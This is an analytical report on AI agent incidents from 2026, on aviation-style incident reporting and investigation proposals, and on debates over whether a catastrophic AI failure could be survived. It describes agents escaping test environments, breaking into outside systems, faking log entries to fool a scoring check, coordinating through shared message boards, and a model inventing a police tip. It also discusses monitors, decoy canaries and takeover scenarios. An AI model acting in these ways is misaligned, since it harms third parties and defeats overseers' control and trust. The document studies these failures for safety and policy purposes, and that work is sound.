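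OpenAI gave the investigators more access than those terms required. It had planned for two days of work but invited them back twice. They first saw about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the third visit they had 1,196 selected by a simple search, which gave OpenAI much less influence over what they read. They took no payment beyond the free credits, and they state that they disclosed in the report any removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording. Investigators who depend on an invitation will always have that worry, which the NTSB avoids because it does not need permission from a company like Boeing to publish.

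The limits matter especially in the dispute over the word "rogue". Fortune called the breach a "rogue AI incident", and many other reports used similar language. Critics object that the word makes the agents sound like escaped animals and distracts from people's decisions. OpenAI's staff switched off the filters, gave many agents the same password, and ran a test whose creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. They let the run continue after the June alarm and restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. The term "pilot error" can hide a manufacturer's decisions in much the same way. Yann LeCun blamed the breach on poor isolation, which also puts the responsibility on people.

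The objection is right that OpenAI was responsible. Whatever the agents wrote in their chains of thought, OpenAI built them, ran them and could have stopped them. But the outside investigators had no mandate to examine those decisions, which leaves a gap in the evidence. OpenAI's own report mentions the advice to let the run continue, but its only explanation is that the leaders in charge of incident response had not seen the significance of the message board.

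The managers were only part of the cause. OpenAI had told the agents to use one specific flaw and nothing else, and the agents knew they were going beyond this. Developers could fix every weakness in the test environment and still have a model that looks for the next one. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

OpenAI called the breach "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", a description that is harder to accept than "rogue". The events it listed were the impossible tasks, the agents' persistence over long runs and the messages from other agents. But OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, the test's creators had warned about the tasks, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and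 agents also left messages for one another in the British AI Security Institute's tests.

Official inquiries may eventually look at the decisions. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI developers, but Axios reported that this investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

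### Whether the lesson held

The reports came out five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, far sooner than a final report on an air crash. In that time, OpenAI removed the shared software server from its test environments, cut back their network access, and extended the software that monitors agents' chains of thought to more of its training and testing. It also stopped all use of the research model on July 25.

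The most promising change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. In June, the people on call could decide to let a worrying run continue. The new rule makes stopping the default, which nobody at the FAA had done for the helicopter route over the Potomac.

OpenAI adds that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI is saying so with hindsight, knowing what to look for. An older monitor had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, so earlier detection would not have been enough without a different response.

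On August 18, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

On September 20, twenty-three days after the restart, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The agent did far less damage than the ones in July, and OpenAI reacted much faster than it had in June. But an agent had again found a way past a network limit, as agents had after the repair of July 6, so closing one route at a time has worked poorly against agents, as it did against hijackers.

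OpenAI was slower to disclose other incidents. In late September it revealed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, including a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The Associated Press linked the new pause to those incidents rather than to the chatbot. Other AI developers were running similar agents all summer, much as an airline keeps flying with the same danger when it doesn't hear about a near miss until months later.

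On September 28 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up a launch because of behavior it had seen in testing, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. That is better evidence of learning than any of the repairs to the network. It also means that OpenAI's newest model still had a version of the same problem two months after the breach.

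## Proposals to report and investigate AI incidents as aviation does

The outside experts who examined OpenAI's agents in August 2026 needed the company's permission. Aviation has both NASA's confidential reporting system and the NTSB, which can demand evidence after a crash without the airline's consent. In the second half of 2026, companies, officials and researchers proposed versions of both for AI.

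### Four designs

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) follows NASA's system most closely. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, published a draft for comment on August 4. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange that would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and offer guidance and reusable tests based on them.

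According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any case in which an AI system entered someone else's system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected this was unauthorized. They would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. An Nvidia executive compared the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the best-known incidents, did not belong to the alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive noted in August.

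On October 16, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which helps defend against cyberattacks. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.

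Several of the practices address failures in the Hugging Face case. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a developer should check its strengthened controls before restarting, for example by replaying the incident to see whether they would have caught it. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests with a repair that agents got around the next day. The agencies also want people to verify the main facts, and want models from a different family to cross-check them. The outside investigators at OpenAI relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

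California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. But EU rules do not require an outside investigation, and developers do not have to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

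Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body closer to the NTSB in a September Guardian article, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The body could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. It would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, and the law would protect some confidential information.

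| | SAFE draft | Federal practices | California and EU rules | Proposed investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Members, including companies and researchers | Organizations training or testing advanced agents | AI developers | Government investigators open the case |
| What counts | Mostly security breaches, plus some near misses | Loss of control, and near misses | Incidents above a legal threshold | Serious incidents |
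| Protection for reporters | No safe harbor | No new protection | GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbor | Legal protection for some confidential information |
| Power to investigate | None | None | EU rules require no outside investigation | Can compel documents and testimony |
| Sharing of lessons | SAFE issues recommendations | Mostly voluntary | EU rules require no routine sharing | Investigators tell the public what happened |

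A safe harbor, in this context, is a legal promise that a company will not face some or all penalties for what it reports.

### Is a false police tip an incident?

The federal agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

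On October 9, a week before the agencies published these definitions, Anthropic disclosed several cases that test them. In one, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. Anthropic did not name the agency. The State Department said that it had received 20 incomplete visa applications from Anthropic's AI and had processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the two accounts as the same episode.

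News reports disagree even about when a model submitted 19 of the applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives the date as August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives it as August 2026. An incident report in a common format would presumably have settled the date.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, and he is probably right. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and giving it a practice form implied that it should not. It is less clear that the incident was "significant", because the forms did no apparent damage. SAFE's draft fits less well, because it is hard to call this unauthorized access when anyone can fill in a public form and the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

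The other case looks worse but fits the federal definition less well. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. One page was an appeal for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted a tip to the police, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. The police website flagged the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

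The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A developer could argue that the model followed its instructions and that a person had written them badly. The false tip counts as a control incident only if the instructions implicitly prohibited inventing evidence for the police. Most people would say they did, but under a voluntary system the developer decides what its instructions implied, and it has an interest in deciding that they didn't prohibit this.

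By contrast, an honest mistake can clearly count as a reportable incident. In another of Anthropic's tests, the same model was told to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. SAFE's draft states that intent does not determine whether a company has to report something.

The federal "near miss" also differs from aviation's. In aviation, the false tip would be a near miss because it could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person if a spam filter hadn't happened to stop it. The federal agencies are asking how close an agent came to escaping control, so a developer would have to report the tip as a full incident or not at all.

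It makes sense to define incidents by loss of control, because an agent that escapes from a test has shown that its restrictions do not hold, even if it does no damage. OpenAI's agents had done this by late May, and a duty to report losses of control would have applied then, well before the Hugging Face breach. Rules that cover only serious harm would miss such cases. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and anything that happens during training, testing or a company's internal use, which is where the agents in the Hugging Face breach were running.

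In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objected in December that the federal definition leaves out too much. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. It makes sense to distinguish this from an agent that misbehaves on its own, because the remedies differ, but the company the agent breaks into is harmed in both cases.

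The distinction may also be hard to apply when agents influence each other. OpenAI's agents joined the July attack partly because other agents were doing it, but all of them belonged to OpenAI and nobody had told the group to attack. If one company's agent persuaded another company's agent to join an attack, it would be less clear whether the second agent had acted on instructions from an "adversarial source". That could happen, since an agent in the UK institute's July tests left public messages inviting others to work with it.

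### Months before anyone noticed

Anthropic discovered the police tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, so a reporting deadline would have shortened it only slightly. If SAFE's four business days ran from discovery, Anthropic would have had to file a report by October 2, which would have cut the total from 81 days to 76.

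Other delays were similar or longer. The Mitiga executive writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, apparently the one of the web portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. He adds that Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May by its Gemini model. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents between July and October, and about half affected an outside party.

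This problem is rare in NASA's system, because a pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it. An AI developer may have evidence of an incident in its logs for months without looking. In July, Anthropic searched its hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. It missed a fourth, from January, and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million, about 2 percent, that the scan flagged. Anthropic was relying on Claude to find Claude's own misbehavior, so the federal agencies' advice to use a different family of models is sensible.

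The federal practices are meant to shorten the time before discovery. They include monitors that watch an agent while it works and "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an escaped agent touches them. Victims can also notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. But Hugging Face couldn't alert the developer right away because it didn't know at first which one was responsible. GovAI's brief calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. The Mitiga executive says organizations should also keep their own logs of what agents do on their systems, since an agent cannot easily alter a record that someone else holds.

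### Could one company's report have warned another?

All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a miscommunication between the two companies had left the test machines fully connected. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, and one model kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real.

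Anyone could check for this mistake in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic could have corrected the setup before the later break-ins if it had found the January case promptly and reported it. A contractor that builds tests for several developers could also pass a warning from one client to the rest, if its contracts allowed that. But nobody found the January case until August, so there was nothing to share. Gemini's breach in May and a break-in by one of Meta's agents, which Arnold and Llerena mention, show that other developers also needed better warnings about what their agents could do.

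OpenAI's experience is a stronger reason to think sharing would have helped, because its staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and found its first three cases the next day. If OpenAI had told other developers in May, Anthropic might have searched about eight weeks sooner. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in June, so an early check of the test machines might have prevented it.

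Whether a warning from OpenAI would have helped Anthropic depends on its wording. OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared software server, whereas Anthropic's had an open internet connection from the start. A narrow warning about software servers would not have helped, but advice to check that "offline" tests really were offline would have. OpenAI probably would not have sent a warning anyway, since its staff did not think the signs were serious enough to stop the tests even after the alarm in June. A duty to report near misses works only if staff recognize them or the rules do not leave the decision to staff.

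### Confidentiality and accountability

Companies have legal reasons to keep quiet about their failures. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what went wrong and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to other developers. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI says the case has no merit. National Law Review notes that the federal practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court, and advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. A company that follows this advice may share very little of what it learns from an incident with other companies.

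SAFE offers no safe harbor. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", and cybersecurity companies regularly share information about threats. But most of that information is about attacks by other people, which companies can disclose to competitors more easily than their own negligence.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes briefly flying into restricted airspace because another radio call had covered part of a controller's instruction. He reported the incident because he trusted NASA's system. Accascina likes the idea of SAFE but thinks it lacks an independent public body like NASA. SAFE's participants would run it, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". He proposes that reports stay confidential while the lessons become public, and that a company be able to correct errors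 but not be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

That is a good default, but it will be harder to keep reporters anonymous in AI than in aviation. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could have written it. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would identify the company immediately. AI incident reporting will therefore have to rely more on protection from punishment, and less on anonymity, than aviation reporting does.

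Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after so many failures. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without waiting for the pilot's report, while the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until the companies disclosed them. Accascina said this was a good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

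By contrast, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers after Anthropic's disclosures in October to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said this was "not optional". PJ Media noted that the force named no penalties. At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, within a week of the force's statement, the federal agencies published their voluntary practices, which only recommend reporting.

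The task force also includes consumer protection officials, and the Federal Trade Commission has been investigating AI developers. Companies may be as reluctant to admit mistakes to these officials as pilots were to admit them to the FAA before NASA took over collecting reports. NIST would be a better place to send near-miss reports because, like NASA, it has technical expertise and does not regulate the industry. The federal practices suggest sending voluntary reports to NIST, but also to the NSA.

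Confidentiality works poorly for serious incidents. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic to ask whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed strange network traffic before July 23, and who was supposed to review the logs. According to the letter, the office was asking a second time because Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. An investigator with the power that Arnold and Llerena propose could demand the logs and interview both companies' staff. It could also examine managers' decisions, which the outside investigators at OpenAI had no mandate to do.

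Such an investigator would have the NTSB's weaknesses. Its final reports might take years, so it would also need to publish early findings, and its recommendations might achieve nothing if nobody had to respond to them. GovAI suggests requiring developers to write a plan for fixing each failure and having somebody check that they carry it out. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Without such rules, logs could be deleted before an investigator arrives.

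Judging by aviation, AI needs both confidential reporting and compulsory investigations, with a clear rule for which incidents go to which. A developer could confidentially tell NIST about an AI system's failed attempt to escape, and lawmakers could bar anyone from using that report against the developer in court. These protections should not cover incidents that harmed outsiders or that the company tried to hide. Victims could still sue over the harm, using evidence from other sources. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has similar limits.

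The federal system was still in development at the end of 2026. In November, NIST announced plans to revise its main guide to handling computer security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, which would include a false tip to the police.

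## Whether a serious failure of advanced AI could be survived

Reporting and investigating failures makes a technology safer only if people are still alive afterward and able to change what they built. Aviation has always met this condition, but some researchers think a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, which would leave nobody able to investigate and fix the failure. Others think such a disaster is very unlikely, or that smaller failures will teach people enough to prevent it.

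### Disasters that leave no investigators

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls a risk endurable if people can recover from the damage or cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. For example, a car theft is endurable for the car's owner, while a genocide is terminal for the people it targets. An existential risk is terminal for everyone. It would wipe out intelligent life from Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become.

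Humanity has survived both world wars, the Black Death and Chernobyl, terrible as they were for their victims. Disasters of these kinds have happened many times, and people learned to manage them by trial and error. With existential risks, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee such a disaster and pay to prevent it before one had ever happened. He doubted that they would do this well, because people may not have enough fear of a disaster nobody has seen, and companies have too little reason to pay for prevention that benefits everybody.

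His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but if the fear had been right, nobody would have lived to learn from the test.

Bostrom's conclusion is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that AI can fail in a way nobody survives. It does show a gap in the historical evidence, because every accident recorded in aviation, medicine and nuclear power left somebody alive to record it. Even long records therefore cannot show how likely an unsurvivable failure is.

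### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose scenario of a sudden AI takeover LeCun rejects, argued in a 2022 essay that advanced AI can fail in this way and probably will. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, publishes a copy of the essay with a newer introduction. The argument begins with the claim that a highly intelligent AI can have almost any goal, so it will not automatically be kind. The second claim is that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and hide its intentions until it is nearly certain of winning.

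Yudkowsky describes a "dangerous" level of intelligence. One example is a system that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Another is a system that could design microscopic self-copying machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. He argues that a misaligned system at this level would kill everybody, so developers have to get alignment right on what he calls the "first critical try". They can learn from weaker systems beforehand but not from a catastrophic failure at that level.

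He would accept a powerful system with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also expects that people would solve the problem within about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, and that the solution might turn out to be simple.

Yudkowsky's example is the choice of a mathematical function inside neural networks. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid, a fragile function that passes training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually adopted the ReLU, a much simpler and better function that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Yudkowsky fears that developers will make the critical try with methods as fragile as the sigmoid.

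In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares compare the problem to engineering projects that cannot be repaired after a failure, such as space probes. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they cannot bring it back to replace a part after launch. The comparison understates the risk they describe, because a space agency that loses a probe can build another.

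It is much less certain that a dangerous system's first serious failure would wipe out humanity. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI orders proteins by email and persuades somebody to combine them. The result is a tiny factory that builds machines able to spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. He considers this a lower bound on what a superior intelligence could do, but nobody has built such machines, and a plan with so many untried steps could fail partway, leaving people a near miss to study.

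Yudkowsky would expect the AI to wait until it was nearly sure of success. That depends on how well it judges its chances, and capable systems can misjudge their situation badly. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about a scoring check that did not exist.

### What weaker systems can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but he expects them to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky often treats the need to succeed on that try as if it meant developers could learn nothing beforehand. Christiano agrees that alignment would be incredibly hard if developers had to solve it without experiments or failures.

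Even when a system must not fail in use, engineers can study its failures in tests. Passengers on the Comet, an early jet airliner, needed the cabin to hold on every flight, but engineers could learn how it failed by bursting one in a water tank. Similarly, developers can study deception in an AI model that is too weak to do much harm.

The incidents of 2026 support Christiano, because they show that at least some weak systems fail visibly before strong ones exist. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments, ignored the limits on their task and faked entries in the logs of their own actions. Yudkowsky worries about these kinds of behavior, and they appeared in systems that people could still switch off.

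Yudkowsky argues in his essay that lessons from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. A developer cannot let an AI do something lethal, see whether people die, and then train it not to do that again. All training has to take place where mistakes are safe, and the good behavior has to carry over to conditions where mistakes could be lethal. A more intelligent system also has options that its predecessors lacked, so a problem that developers patched in a weak model may return in a strong one.

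Some problems might not appear until the AI is dangerous. A model that could not overpower its developers has never faced the choice of whether to do so, so its good behavior is weak evidence of how a model with that ability would behave.

Developers can try to create future problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky says that for this to be enough, they would have to predict all the problems that will matter, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still work on stronger systems. He also guesses, from ignorance rather than data, that if deliberately deceiving the developers is a typical problem, about half of the others will first appear after it does. The log tampering of 2026 may be an early form of this deception, although the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scoring program, not people. If it is, then by his guess perhaps half of the problems are still to come.

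One can take this counter-reply seriously without believing in superintelligence. Downer's doubts about Concorde are a milder version of it, since Concorde was too unlike earlier airliners for their record to be a good guide.

Lessons from the failures of weak systems also have to change what people do. They make little difference if people see the failures and carry on, as OpenAI's staff did after the June alarm.

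### Slow adoption and resilience

Some critics of the survivability objection doubt that a critical try will ever come. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and oppose treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They expect it to transform society, but gradually. *At a glance*, their guide to their essays, summarizes one as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

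The main reason to think a serious failure could be survived is that organizations change slowly. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, tells Yascha Mounk that many bottlenecks stand between an AI's abilities and its effects on the world. He expects both the good and the bad effects to arrive over decades, not months or years. If so, a power company would let AI run small tasks long before it let AI run the grid, and would see many of the AI's failures while engineers could still take over.

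Resilience is the ability to absorb damage and recover. For example, a hospital with paper records and offline backups can keep treating patients after an AI agent wrecks its computers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on every model being well aligned.

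The Hugging Face breach is mixed evidence for this view. OpenAI's agents broke into the company even though it had not adopted them, and slow adoption does not restrain an agent that takes access without permission. But resilience helped, since Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out. Resilience would be less useful against the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind, which could find and disable the backups first.

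In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct unless there is a future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Researchers can partly test for this. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team sees a widening gap between such work and tasks whose answers a computer can check. If later agents pass such tests, one of the main reasons for expecting gradual change will be weaker.

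### A hundred failures at 1 percent each

Simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose people need to learn from *n* failures before advanced AI is safe, and each failure has a probability *q* of being unrecoverable. If the failures are independent and *q* never changes, the chance of getting through all of them is

*(1 − q)ⁿ*

If each of 100 failures carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Disaster is therefore more likely than not, even though the risk looks small on each occasion. The table gives the chance of getting through for other values.

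| Chance that a failure is unrecoverable | 10 failures | 100 failures | 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 10 percent | 35 percent | 0.003 percent | Practically zero |

The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 incidents between July and October 2026, and at that pace a hundred failures would take about a year. But nobody has measured *q*, and people's estimates of it differ by many orders of magnitude.

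LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute *q*, the chance that a failure is unrecoverable. If *q* is close enough to zero, society can survive thousands of failures, as aviation could. Christiano replies that lessons can come from laboratory experiments on weak models, which have almost no chance of ending in catastrophe. If most of the hundred lessons come from such experiments, the total risk is much lower than 63 percent.

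Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that *q* stays the same. Suppose that 90 failures of weak systems each have a 0.01 percent chance of being unrecoverable, and that 10 later failures of strong systems each have a 10 percent chance. The chance of surviving all 100 is about 35 percent, almost the same as before. But there is a 99 percent chance that the first 90 will all be recoverable, and by then people may have concluded that AI failures are survivable. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic than this, because he thinks a single failure at the dangerous level would be unrecoverable.

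Learning can also bring *q* down. If it starts at 1 percent and people learn enough from each failure to cut it by a twentieth, the chance of getting through a hundred failures rises from 37 to 82 percent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues, without giving numbers, that it is wrong to imagine building AI as rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk.

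### Slowing down so that learning can keep up

If more capable models raise the risk and learning lowers it, the outcome depends on which happens faster. In a hypothetical series of ten model generations, each has one serious failure, and the first failure has a 1 percent chance of being unrecoverable. Greater capability doubles that chance with each generation. If developers learn enough from each model to halve the risk before the next one arrives, it stays at 1 percent, and the chance of surviving all ten failures is 90 percent. If they have time to cut the risk by only a quarter, it grows by half with each generation, and the chance of surviving all ten falls to 27 percent.

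In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had persuaded him to favor slowing down AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and no better aligned. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

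He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend that time improving the companies' operations, aligning models with human values, working out what happens inside them, and testing them for longer.

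The first part of this argument is convincing. Even the quick reports on the Hugging Face breach took about six weeks, nearly as long as a leading model typically keeps its lead, so developers had very little time to apply the lessons before the next model arrived.

The figure of a year or two has much less support. At aviation's pace of roughly one halving per decade, two years would reduce a risk by only about 13 percent. AI developers can probably learn faster, but nobody knows how much faster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out if this stopped being true.

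### Critics who want more, and critics who want something else

Amodei's second essay, published in November, proposed laws to slow AI down, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the median delays from this and from two smaller steps by Anthropic.

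| Measure | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Delaying one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |

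The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longest waiting period is based on generous assumptions: that the period starts in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement. Even with these assumptions, the waiting period would gain less than half of the year that Amodei considers valuable.

Lifland also thinks a year is far too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. China is not that far behind the United States, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without letting it win.

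Yudkowsky's essay raises a more basic objection to delay, which is that even if the leading companies hold back, less careful developers will reach the same abilities later as hardware and published methods improve. Delay would give people more time to prepare for the first critical try, but not a second try.

Other critics doubt that AI companies should set the pace. Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. The investor David Sacks also questioned Amodei's motives, while Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development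 slow down?*. A selfish motive is a good reason to have outsiders check whether the companies have slowed down, though it would not make the argument for slowing down wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the outside evaluators meant to do this are not getting the full employee-like access the companies promised.

Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they criticize people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. If capable models will spread anyway, the extra months are most useful when hospitals, banks and governments spend them preparing for failures. Most of the uses Amodei lists for the time concern the models themselves.

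Governments were unenthusiastic at first. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, although a hotline does not slow AI development.

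Amodei still opposes a complete pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe AI is possible. However, researchers could keep learning during a pause by studying the "gold mine" of existing models. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the danger of an authoritarian state building advanced AI first, so Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons.
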